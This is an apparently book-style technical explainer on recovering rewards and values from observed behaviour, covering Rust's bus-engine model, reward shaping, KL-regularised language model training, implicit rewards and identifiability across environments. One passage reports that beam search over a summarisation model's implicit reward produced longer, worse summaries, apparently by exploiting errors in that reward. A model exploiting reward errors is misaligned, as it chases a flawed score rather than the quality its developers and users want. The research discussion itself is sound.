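Rawat and Rust trace the method to economics. Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that choice probabilities determine the differences between action values. If the observer also knows the reward of one reference action in each state, all the other values and rewards follow. Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 analysis relies on the same kind of reference action. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this requirement, so that the observer only has to know the average reward in each state under some reference policy.

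A wrong anchor fits the data as well as the right one. An anchor supplies one number per state, which is exactly as many as the behaviour leaves undetermined, so the behaviour can't be used to check the anchor. The columns of the table differ only by shaping, which doesn't change soft-optimal choices either. More data would allow more precise estimates of 0.95 and 0.6, but every column would still fit.

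We therefore need knowledge of the situation to justify an anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction online and decide after each episode whether to continue. The anchor is the assumption that a reader who quits gets nothing from the story afterwards, which seems reasonable. Rawat and Rust also cite a study of professional tennis players choosing where to serve. There the whole reward is known, since the server wins the game or doesn't, so the choices can reveal what the players believe about their chances.

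Rust instead sets the running cost of a fresh engine to zero, because the overall level of costs does not affect behaviour, and assumes that a replacement costs the same at any mileage. In the two-state bus, these assumptions give a replacement cost of 4.82 and an extra running cost of 2.54 for a worn bus. The values of the fresh and worn states are −18.20 and −20.28, so the difference is again 2.08.

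After a replacement the bus is in the same condition whatever it was before, so if replacing also costs the same, its action value is the same in both states. The soft value of a new bus then exceeds that of a worn one by α times the logarithm of the ratio of their replacement frequencies, α log(0.4/0.05) ≈ 2.08α. The discount rate affects the costs we infer from the manager's behaviour but, under this anchor, not this difference in value.

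The assumption could still be wrong. Rust's replacement cost is the price of an engine minus a fixed scrap value for the old one. If an engine with 300,000 miles on it sold for less than one with 100,000, replacement would cost more at high mileage. The estimated difference in value between the buses would then be partly wrong, and we couldn't detect the error from how well the model fits the data.

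### Predictions that survive a wrong anchor

The right anchor isn't needed to compare the returns of two policies from the same starting state, because a wrong anchor only adds shaping, which cannot change the difference between them. Starting from a New bus, always keeping the engine returns 25.31 in the first column of the table and always replacing it returns 0. In the second column, the returns are 0 and −25.31, so the difference is the same. Van der Laan and colleagues build on this to estimate how much better one policy is than another without knowing the reward, by using the logarithm of the observed policy as the reward. In the last column, the returns are −4.65 and −29.96, and the difference is again 25.31.

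The three reward functions predict the same new behaviour if a change adds a known amount to some rewards and leaves the dynamics alone. For example, if the city pays the manager a subsidy of 1 for each replacement, solving the soft Bellman equation again with any of the three shows the chance of replacing a worn engine rising from 40% to 58%. The subsidy has to be in units of α, so someone who only knows it in dollars also needs a price to convert it, as Rust had. The predicted effect of a 10% tax on the replacement cost, however, depends on the reward function. In the first column replacing costs nothing, so the tax has no effect there.

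A change in the dynamics causes a worse problem, because two sets of rewards that predict the same past choices can predict opposite responses to the change. Suppose a better engine has a 50% chance of staying New when the manager keeps it. With the rewards from the first column, the chance of replacing a worn engine rises from 40% to 60%, because the benefit of a new engine now lasts longer. With the rewards from the second column, it falls from 40% to 35%.

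Rawat and Rust report a similar failure in robotics. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged ant by imitation, using a method whose learned reward depended on the dynamics of the training environment. When they disabled two of its legs, the ant failed completely. A method that separates the reward from the shaping term let the ant develop a new crawling gait.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) studied which predictions depend on the anchor. According to Rawat and Rust, they urge caution because predicted behaviour and welfare under a new policy can be sensitive to the anchor, but they also find important classes of predictions that do not depend on it. Observing the same person under sufficiently different dynamics can remove most of the ambiguity.

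### Whether the noise model is right

So far we have assumed that the choices vary in the way the formula requires. With two actions, we can't confirm this from frequencies alone, because any smooth distribution of shocks with no upper or lower limit can match each frequency exactly with some value difference.

The choice of shock distribution matters most for rare actions. Zurcher replaced about 0.7% of engines in an average month. If we treat that as the probability of replacement in a single state, extreme-value shocks imply that keeping the engine is 4.9 units better than replacing it, while normally distributed shocks with the same spread imply 4.4. At a replacement frequency of 5%, the two distributions give almost the same difference.

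The variation could also come from mistakes. Skalse and colleagues consider a Boltzmann-rational agent, which computes the ordinary $Q^*$, as if it would always act optimally after the current choice, and then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$. Their Theorem 3.3 shows that the same ambiguity remains for this agent as for a soft-optimal one, but the value differences are not the same. In the two-state bus, New is worth 2.54 more than Worn if replacing earns 0, and the same as Worn if keeping earns 0. Skalse and colleagues warn that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, so methods that assume either will often use a false model.

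Shocks may also be larger in some states than in others, and worn buses plausibly produce more surprises. If α were 2 for a worn bus and 1 for a new one, and replacing earned 0, the difference in value would be 1.16 instead of 2.08. If α were more than about 3.3 for a worn bus, New would again be worth less than Worn, even with the right anchor.

Rust tested one part of the noise model, the assumption that, given a bus's mileage, this month's shocks are unrelated to last month's. He calls this a strong assumption. A service bay that is full in March, for example, may well still be full in April. If the assumption holds, knowing whether Zurcher replaced the engine last month should not help predict this month's decision once the current mileage is known. For the newer buses, it did help predict the decision (p = 0.004), and the evidence against the assumption was stronger for all the buses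 together. Rust suggests that some buses may differ persistently from others in ways the model does not include.

For the 1975 buses, the test found no strong evidence against the assumption (p = 0.15). But that group had only 33 replacements, so the test may have missed a violation.

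## Language models trained with a KL penalty: value up to one constant per prompt

Rust had to estimate Zurcher's choice probabilities from ten years of records, but anyone who can run a language model can read its probabilities directly, because the model computes one for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers often keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. If that training reached its optimum, comparing the two versions' probabilities can determine the values for each prompt, except for one unknown constant per prompt.

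Reinforcement learning usually comes after a model has learned to predict text. The reward comes from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks the final answer. Such rewards are imperfect, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is α times the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the responses $y$ that the new model π gives to prompt $x$. Training therefore aims to maximise

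$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

If the reference gives every response the same probability, this is the randomness bonus from the bus example plus a constant.

As with the randomness bonus, the expression in brackets must be the same for every response at the optimum. This common number is the highest value the objective can reach for the prompt. We call it $V^*(x)$. Rearranging gives

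$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+V^*(x)$$

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same optimum with a Lagrange multiplier. The probabilities must sum to one, which also gives a formula for the value:

$$V^*(x)=\alpha\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turned this identity into a training method. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and under a standard model, the chance that they prefer the first depends only on the difference between the two rewards. $V^*(x)$ cancels from that difference. Developers can therefore train the policy on the comparisons, using α times the log-ratio as an implicit reward, without first training a separate reward model.

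### The missing constant

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference gives each a probability of ½, and α = 1.

| First answer, second answer | Rewards 1 and 0 | Rewards 101 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.731, 0.269 |
| α × log-ratio | 0.380, −0.620 | 0.380, −0.620 |
| $V^*$ | 0.620 | 100.620 |

The policy shows that the first answer's reward is exactly 1 higher, but not whether the prompt's value is 0.620 or 100.620. In the first column, the policy's average reward is 0.731 and its KL penalty is 0.111, so the value is 0.620.

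If we know that rewards are always 0 or 1, the policy and the reference give back the value. The two rewards differ by 1, so the second must be 0, and $V^*$ is 0 − (−0.620) = 0.620. We wouldn't even need to know α, because the difference between the two log-ratios is 1/α. This fails if every answer has the same reward. The optimal policy is then identical to the reference, and the prompt is worth 1 if every answer is right and 0 if every answer is wrong. (The chess positions in which every legal move was optimal had the same problem.)

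The reference model's average reward on the prompt is also enough to determine the constant. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, writes the constant as this average reward plus α times the KL divergence from the reference to the optimal policy. In the example, this is 0.5 + 0.120 = 0.620. We can compute the divergence from the two models, so the average reward is the only additional information we need.

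The divergence also explains why the implicit rewards of *preferred* responses often fall during preference training, which puzzled people who trained models this way. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that the average log-ratio over the reference's own responses is minus the KL divergence from the reference to the policy. It starts at zero and must become negative as the policy changes. Developers usually prepare the reference by training it on the preferred responses, so the average implicit reward of those responses has to fall too, even though their true reward hasn't changed. In the table, the reference's answers have an average implicit reward of −0.120 in both columns, although their average true reward is 0.5 in one and 100.5 in the other.

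As with the ordinary Bellman equation, someone who knows the reward can find $V^*$ without the trained policy. Brantley, Chen and colleagues do this for maths problems with rewards of 0 and 1 in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025). They sample eight answers per problem from the reference policy and put the average of $e^{r/\alpha}$ into the formula above. If three of the eight are right and α = ½, the estimate is 0.611. They then train the policy so that α times each log-ratio matches the reward minus this estimate. Each training step needs only one new answer per problem, and they report training up to twice as fast as two common methods, with similar accuracy.

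### From whole answers to tokens

A model writes its answer one token at a time, so we can also ask what a half-written answer is worth. The state is then the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics just append the token to the text. Usually there is no discounting. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of their log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues show that for each token $a$ that takes text $s$ to text $s'$,

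$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

Suppose the only reward comes at the end, and we count it as the value of the finished response. Then $r(s,a)$ is zero at every step, and α times each log-ratio is the change in value from adding that token.

Suppose the first token picks method A or B for a maths problem, and the second gives answer C or D. Both answers are correct after method A, but only C is correct after method B. The reference policy gives each option a probability of ½, and α is 1.

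| Text so far | Policy's probability for the last token | Log-ratio | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | – | – | 0.828 |
| A | 0.594 | 0.172 | 1 |
| A, then C or D | 0.5 each | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.406 | −0.208 | 0.620 |
| B, then C | 0.731 | 0.380 | 1 |
| B, then D | 0.269 | −0.620 | 0 |

An observer who knows only the two middle columns can add up the log-ratios from the prompt onwards. Method B followed by D gives −0.208 − 0.620 = −0.828, so that response is worth 0.828 less than the prompt. All the responses start from the same prompt, so the prompt's value is the only unknown number in the whole tree. With the buses, every state had its own unknown number. Here we know that every token before the last has zero reward, which fixes the value of every later state relative to the prompt's.

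Small errors in the log-ratios add up over a long response. If each log-ratio were too high by 0.01, the estimated value after 1,000 tokens would be too high by 10α.

Separately estimated values can cause a different problem when a program uses them to choose tokens. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference chooses evenly among three letters and a response is acceptable if it never contains the third. On average, half the letters in an acceptable response should be *a*. If the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the last letter is *a*, the program picks *a* 52.4% of the time. The excess is hard to notice in a short response, but a response of 10,000 letters would contain about 5,240 *a*s on average instead of 5,000, and the standard deviation is only about 50.

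They also prove that errors don't grow with length in this way if the estimates are the exact values for some other reward. Values computed by summing a policy's log-ratios always meet this condition, because they are exact for the reward that the log-ratios define.

The same cancellation makes a separate value function unnecessary for some kinds of search. According to Rafailov and colleagues, searching for the text with the best combination of reward, reference probability and future value gives the same result as searching for the most probable text under the optimal policy. They tested this with a model that summarises Reddit posts. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-approved one by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and this rate fell. Rafailov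 and colleagues suggest that the search was exploiting errors in the implicit reward.

### Unknown rewards along the way

The sums work only if we know the rewards for the intermediate tokens. Suppose the model also earns 10 for choosing method B and loses 10 on the next token, whatever it is. The optimal policy does not change, but the value just after choosing B falls to 0.620 − 10 = −9.380. The log-ratio for B is still −0.208, which now equals 10 − 9.380 − 0.828.

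This is potential-based shaping again, with a potential of 10 after B. People who compare finished responses can't detect it either, because the two extra rewards cancel by the end. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards related in this way produce the same preferences and the same policy.

They also conclude that any language model is the optimal policy for *some* reward per token. Before computing probabilities, a model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. We can treat these scores as action values and infer a reward from them, even for a model that has had no reinforcement learning. But ordinary training on text doesn't determine the overall level of the logits at each point in the text. Adding 5 to all the logits at one point leaves every probability unchanged but changes the rewards we infer for the tokens on either side of it.

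If we add these inferred rewards over a complete response, the arbitrary levels cancel. With α = 1, the total is the response's log probability plus a constant for the prompt, so it ranks responses to that prompt by their probability under the model. If the model learned from human writing, the total measures how likely people are to write a response. It measures how good the response is only if people wrote as soft-optimal agents for the reward we care about.

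In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) change the training instead of reading rewards from an ordinary model. They add a term to next-token prediction that links the values of successive pieces of text, and they report signs that this makes the extracted rewards more robust.

### Tools with random results

When a language model acts as an agent, part of the text comes from outside the model, such as from websites, programs or customers. Suppose an agent asks a booking system for a seat. The system answers "available" or "sold out" with equal probability, and the final reward is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, whatever the agent writes afterwards. The value is 0.5 before the reply and 1 or 0 after it. The log-ratios don't capture this jump, because the agent's policy didn't choose the reply. If the two rewards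 were swapped, the agent's policy would be the same.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when results are random, the log-ratio contains the *average* value of the possible next states instead of the value of the state that actually follows. Adding up log-ratios along a conversation therefore no longer gives the change in value. Zhang notes that a tool whose output depends only on the preceding text, such as a calculator, does not cause this problem.

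But a single log-ratio still measures how good an action was when the agent took it. Multiplied by α, it equals $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, and $Q^*$ already averages over what the tool may return. Oh and colleagues call this quantity the progress advantage. They describe it as a comparison with the policy's average action, which isn't quite right, because $V^*$ here also subtracts the penalty. If the description were exact, the policy's log-ratios would average zero, but in the example with two answers they average 0.731 × 0.380 − 0.269 × 0.620 = 0.111.

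### Scoring agents with log-ratios

To test the progress advantage, Oh and colleagues compared publicly available models with their earlier versions, such as Qwen3.5-9B with Qwen3.5-9B-Base. In one experiment, two models made eight attempts at each task in four benchmarks, which covered online shopping, airline customer service and other work with tools. A scoring method then chose one of the eight attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the benchmarks.

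| How the attempt was chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Best of three methods based on the model's confidence | 31.4 | 55.8 |
| Best of three trained reward models | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Perfect choice | 45.4 | 67.5 |

Most of the gain came from two benchmarks. In the shopping tasks, Qwen's success rate rose from 26.4% to 42%, and in the airline tasks, Gemma's rose from 34.5% to 48%. In the other two, the progress advantage did no better than a single attempt in which the model always picked its most probable token.

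A second experiment measured how often the progress advantage was higher for a randomly chosen successful conversation than for a randomly chosen failed one. Random scores would get 0.5. In the airline tasks, the progress advantage got between 0.72 and 0.87 for four models, but there were only 50 conversations per model. In the retail tasks, it got between 0.66 and 0.72. A larger commercial model that judged the same retail conversations got at least 0.85 for three of the four models.

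To get these scores, Oh and colleagues tried several ways of combining the log-ratios, rather than simply summing them, and used the best for each task. This favours their method, although they report that it also beats the alternatives with one fixed rule. For choosing among attempts, for example, averaging the log-ratios within each step and taking the lowest average worked well. This may be a good way to find mistakes, but it doesn't estimate the value of the conversation.

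A smaller experiment comes closer to testing the identity. Oh and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on two puzzle games, so they knew which model was the reference. In Sokoban, where players push boxes around a grid, the result of every move is certain. In FrozenLake, the intended move succeeds only 80% of the time. They took 64 new puzzles from each game, had the trained model play each one 128 times, and used the average log-ratio to pick one attempt per puzzle.

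In Sokoban, this method picked a successful attempt for every puzzle. With an earlier base model in place of the true reference, the gain over choosing at random was only 4.1 percentage points. In FrozenLake, the true reference and the substitutes gave similar improvements, all well short of a perfect choice. That fits the theory, since log-ratios measure the quality of the moves and not whether the player slipped.

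The Sokoban result also makes the experiments with public models harder to interpret. Developers rarely release the exact model that reinforcement learning started from, and the base model usually differs from it because of other training in between. A log-ratio computed against the base model then mixes the effects of the reward with those of the other training.

### Implicit and explicit reward models

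Training on preferences avoids this problem because the reference is known. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit rewards with those from an explicit reward model. Both reward models start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss function. The explicit model computes its reward with one extra layer on top of the language model's hidden representation, the list of numbers the network uses to summarise the text. The implicit model's reward is α times the log-ratio.

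In the clearest experiment, the prompts were questions about whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. They then tested the reward models on paraphrases of those responses. The table shows the share of pairs that each kind ranked correctly, averaged over four small language models.

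| Responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased, prompts used in training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased, new prompts | 1 | 0.019 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases almost exactly backwards. This happens because the probabilities of all possible tokens must sum to one. If training makes "Yes" more probable, other tokens must lose probability, and "Sure" is likely to lose some because it is a plausible alternative in the same place. The implicit reward for "Sure" then falls, even though it means the same thing as "Yes". Tokens don't compete in this way in the explicit model, because its reward for "Sure" depends only on the hidden representation, which is similar for words with similar meanings.

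Razin and colleagues prove a simplified version for one-token responses when training changes only the last layer. The implicit model then stays at exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens that did not occur in training, no matter how long training lasts.

They found a milder version of the effect in six models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on a large set of ordinary chat comparisons. The explicit models were usually more accurate on new responses from the same source and on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. When the subject changed to maths or code, the implicit models did as well or better. Implicit rewards therefore depend more on the exact wording, but they are not worse in general.

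An earlier explanation was that an implicit reward model has the harder task, because it must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit models never produced a correct route, yet they ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models.

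This is possible because the implicit reward depends on the probability relative to the reference. If the reference gives a correct route a probability of one in a trillion and training multiplies that by 100, the route's implicit reward is high, but the model will still almost never produce it. Someone who only read the model's answers would conclude that it had learned nothing about these routes, so finding the values requires access to the probabilities.

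### How close to optimal the models are

The identity assumes an optimal policy. In one sense, every policy meets this assumption, because, as Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, a policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward. In practice, that reward may differ from the one the developers wanted the model to learn.

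The models that ranked paraphrases backwards were clearly not at the intended optimum, where two wordings with the same reward would have the same log-ratio.

A policy can be very close to optimal by the usual measure and still have misleading log-ratios. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a policy's objective falls short of the best possible value by α times the policy's KL divergence from the optimal policy. This divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so rare responses hardly affect it. Suppose α is 0.1 and the optimal policy gives some response a probability of one in a million, but the trained policy gives it one in a billion. The objective falls by only about 0.0000001, but the response's implicit reward is too low by 0.1 × log 1,000 = 0.69, which is most of the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Scoring a model's own typical answers is therefore safer than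 scoring answers from another source.

Even on typical answers, models trained on maths problems appear to stop well short of the optimum. Brantley and colleagues used α = 0.001 for the main stage of training. With this α, the optimal model's odds of a right answer would be $e^{1000}$ times the reference's, so it would practically always be right on any problem the reference could ever solve. But their largest model improved only from 62.8% to 76.2% on a standard test. The test problems were new, so some of the shortfall may come from poor generalisation.

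The targets in that training are also impossible to reach. Brantley and colleagues estimated $V^*$ with α = ½ because that gives smoother estimates. For a problem that the reference solves three times in eight, the estimate is 0.611, but the correct value for α = 0.001 is 0.999. To match the target, every right answer would need a log-ratio of (1 − 0.611)/0.001 = 389, and the right answers' total probability would be far above 1. The method still trains good models, so good results are not evidence that the identity holds.

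They also measured how far four training methods moved the largest model from its reference. The four resulting models had similar accuracy, but their KL divergence from the reference ranged from 0.078 to 0.172. This kind of objective has only one optimal policy, so at most one of the four models can have reached it. Fan says more generally that common training algorithms optimise approximations to the objective. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they assume public models are close to optimal, and that outsiders can hardly check this without the training details.

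### Group averages and training without a penalty

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for training models on problems with checkable answers. It samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

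If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the differences from it are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Rewards of 101, 100, 100 and 101 give the same differences. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes the average by the same amount, so subtracting the average removes the constant. This doesn't harm the policy, but the model can't learn from the training signal whether a prompt is worth 0.620 or 100.620.

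If we know that rewards are 0 or 1, we can again recover the level in most cases. If seven of eight responses are right, the differences are 0.125 for the right ones and −0.875 for the wrong one, so the average must have been 0.875. But if all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero, and we can't tell the two cases apart. Yamashita and colleagues point out that the model learns nothing from the prompt in either case.

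GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes their scale. Rewards of 100 and 0 then have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0.

Many developers also leave out the KL penalty. With α = 0, the optimal policy gives the best answer probability 1 however slightly its value exceeds the others', so the log-ratios would no longer measure that difference.

Real training stops before the probabilities reach 0 and 1, so the log-ratios are finite. Oh and colleagues argue that the log-ratios remain meaningful for methods that replace the KL penalty with clipping, which limits how far an update can change the probability of a response. They prove that if each final probability differs from the reference's by at most a small fraction ε, the KL divergence is at most about ε²/2. But a policy can be close to the reference without making the best trade-off between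 reward and distance. Clipping also usually limits only the change in each update, so the total change can become large over many updates.

Suppose the limit is 20% and the reference gives two answers a probability of ½ each. One round of updates can then move these probabilities to about 0.6 and 0.4, whether the first answer is better by 1 or by 100. Further rounds widen the gap. The log-ratio still shows which answer is better, but its size depends on how long training lasted.

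## One agent in several environments: how changes of behaviour reveal values

So far we have watched each agent in a single environment. An observer who can change the environment and see how the agent's behaviour changes can often measure values that no single policy reveals.

In the corridor, where γ = 0.9 and leaving s3 earns 1, state s2 is worth 0.9. Suppose we add a third action in s2, accepting a payment of $m$ and stopping. An optimal agent refuses a payment of 0.5, so carrying on must be worth at least 0.5. It accepts a payment of 1, so carrying on is worth at most 1. Each of these policies gives only an inequality, because a policy shows which option is better but not by how much. But the agent switches from refusing to accepting at $m$ = 0.9, so we can find the value of carrying on by comparing its policies for different payments. If we already know that the value lies between 0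 and 1, each offer can halve the range, so ten offers locate the value to within 0.001.

Payments also distinguish the three reward functions in the shaping table. All three make the agent walk to the end, but the value of s2 is 0.9, 0 and −2 respectively. An agent with the first reward function would refuse a payment of 0.5 to stop at s2, while agents with the other two would accept it. An agent with the third would pay 1 to stop.

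The method works only if we know what the payment is worth to the agent. If we pay in dollars, we learn the value in dollars. The offer must also not change the value of refusing. Suppose that an agent that stays in s2 gets a new offer at the next step, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. It should then refuse anything below about 1.25, because waiting for a better offer is worth more than walking to the end. So 1.25 is not the value of s2 in the original corridor.

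With a soft-optimal agent, two offers are enough to determine both α and the soft action value of going right. The log-odds of accepting rather than going right are $(m-Q(s_2,\text{Right}))/\alpha$, which is linear in $m$. If the odds are 2 to 1 at a payment of 1 and 8 to 1 at a payment of 2, each extra unit of payment multiplies the odds by 4. The odds would therefore be even at a payment of 0.5, so going right has a soft action value of 0.5, and α is 1/log 4 ≈ 0.72.

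### A better engine in place of a payment

Often nobody can make such an offer, but Cao and colleagues prove that changing the environment can also reveal the agent's values. Suppose we know α and the exact policies of a soft-optimal agent in two environments, where it has the same reward $r(s,a)$ but faces different dynamics or a different discount rate. If the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing", a condition explained below, the two policies determine the reward up to one constant added everywhere, and therefore determine the soft values up to a constant too.

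The two-state bus example, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1, shows how a change of behaviour can reveal values. The manager kept a New engine 95% of the time and a Worn one 60% of the time. This behaviour was consistent with one anchor that made New worth 2.08 more than Worn and with another that made it worth 0.46 less. Suppose the manager now gets the better engine, which has a 50% chance of staying New when he keeps it. He then keeps a New engine about 97% of the time and a Worn one about 40%. The log-odds of keeping rise from 2.944 to 3.469 for New and fall from 0.405 to −0.417 for Worn.

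Let $D$ be the difference in value between New and Worn with the old engine, and $D'$ the difference with the better one. Keeping a Worn engine instead of replacing it gives up 0.9$D$ of future value in the first case and 0.9$D'$ in the second. Keeping a New engine gives up 0.9$D$ in the first case but only 0.45$D'$ in the second. Since the rewards haven't changed, these amounts account for all of the change in the log-odds:

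$$-0.822=0.9D-0.9D'\qquad\qquad 0.525=0.9D-0.45D'$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $D'$ = 2.99, and $D$ is then 2.08. We can now confirm from behaviour that replacing an engine earns the same in both states, as we assumed for the first anchor.

The general proof uses the same subtraction. As we saw with the buses, every reward that explains the first policy π equals $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$ for some function $v$. The second policy gives an expression of the same form, which we write with tildes. The reward is the same, so the two expressions are equal:

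$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)}=\Big[\tilde v(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\tilde v(s')\Big]-\Big[v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\Big]$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this is a system of $nk$ linear equations with $2n$ unknown values. Any two solutions differ by a solution of the same system with zeros on the left. Two constant value functions always solve this second system if the constants are in the right ratio. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the second system has no other solutions. The values and the reward are then both known up to a constant.

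Changing only the discount rate γ can be enough to reveal the reward. An agent with γ = 0 would choose by immediate reward alone, so comparing it with a patient agent would separate the reward from the future value. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of changing γ with random rewards and dynamics for 10 states and 5 actions. From a policy with γ = 0.95, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were not the true ones. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the program recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

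A deadline can have a similar effect on a single agent, because the agent's policy changes as time runs out. With one step left, its choices depend only on the immediate rewards and the values of the final states. With two steps left, they also depend on the values of the next states. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and others, show that if we know the final values, these changes in policy can determine a reward that doesn't change over time, again up to a constant. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within $d$ moves, a deadline of $d + 1$ steps is long enough.

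The theorem assumes exact probabilities, and Cao and colleagues warn that the equations may be poorly conditioned, so that small errors in the policies become large errors in the values. If the better engine had only a 1% chance of staying New, the two equations would be almost identical, differing by 0.009$D'$ instead of 0.45$D'$. An error of 0.01 in one of the log-odds would then change the estimate of $D$ by 1.1, compared with 0.02 for the engine with a 50% chance. Estimating the log-odds of a 95% choice with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 210,000 observations, and Rust had 8,156.

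The reward must also be the same in both environments. Rust's two groups of buses probably do not meet this condition, because one of his tests rejected the assumption that they had the same costs.

### Testing whether the environments differ enough

The definition of value-distinguishing is awkward to check, and Cao and colleagues didn't check it in their test. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the check into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They put the matrices $I-\gamma P_a$ and $I-\tilde\gamma\tilde P_a$ side by side for each action, then stack the results for all the actions into one matrix. Its rank is the number of independent equations it contains. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the rank is $2n-1$, one less than the number of unknowns.

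Observers who estimate the dynamics from data can pass this test by accident, because two estimates of the same dynamics differ slightly by chance, and this difference alone usually gives the matrix the required rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a stricter test, in which the second-smallest singular value of the matrix must exceed a threshold that grows with the estimation error.

They also found a common situation in which no number of environments is enough. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything the agent does. If every reward on rainy days were higher by 5, the agent would get the extra reward whatever it did, so its choices would never show whether it likes rain. (An offer to stop would show it, if we know that stopping is worth the same in any weather.)

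The table summarises their experiments. The investment model describes a firm that decides how much capital to buy while its productivity varies at random.

| Environment | States | What differed between the agents observed | Reward determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dynamics, 100 trials | 18 | Dynamics | Up to a constant, every time |
| Grid with random moves | 100 | Chance of a random move (0.4 and 0.2), or the discount rate | Up to a constant |
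| Grid with wind | 400 | How often the wind blows each way | No |
| Investment model | 400 | Size of productivity shocks | No, rank 552 instead of 799 |
| Investment model, reward built from three known features | 400 | Size of productivity shocks | Exactly |

In the grid with wind and the unrestricted investment model, the recovered rewards were wrong but still gave the right policy in the new environments tested. Rolland and colleagues prove that when a new environment would add no information about the reward, every reward that fits the earlier policies also gives an optimal policy there. In the grid, after four agents had faced different winds, a fifth added no information. They then trained an agent with the recovered reward under a new wind, and its policy matched the one from the true reward. The same held in the investment model when they raised the size of the shocks to 0.6, after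 observing firms at 0.02 and 0.04.

### Choosing what the agent faces

These results take the environments as given. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the experimenter place the agent in an environment with any dynamics. The experimenter finds the reward by binary search.

The gambles from the corridor section suggest why this works. If we set the odds ourselves and halve the possible range after each answer, we can use ten choices to locate one state's value between two others to within a thousandth of the gap between them. Cao and colleagues describe the result as determining a state-only reward up to scale and a constant, while Rolland and colleagues mention only the constant. An ordinary optimal agent's choices leave the scale undetermined too, because doubling every reward changes none of them in any environment.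 We also need many environments for such an agent, compared with perhaps only two for a soft-optimal one, because each of the ordinary agent's choices gives only an inequality.

Experimenters can rarely build arbitrary environments, so Amin and Singh also consider the case where the experimenter has a fixed list of environments and tries to pick the few that narrow down the reward most. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes a related approach in which the learner chooses one environment after another for a human expert to act in.

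A change of environment can also include a change in how other agents behave. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds, with wildlife rangers and poachers as one application. Suppose the rangers patrol the north of a park on half of all days. A poacher who earns −4 there on patrolled days and 8 on other days averages 2, and so does one who earns 0 on patrolled days and 4 on others. Against this patrol, the two behave identically. If the rangers patrol the north on three days out of four, the averages become −1 and 1, so only the first poacher has reason to stay away.

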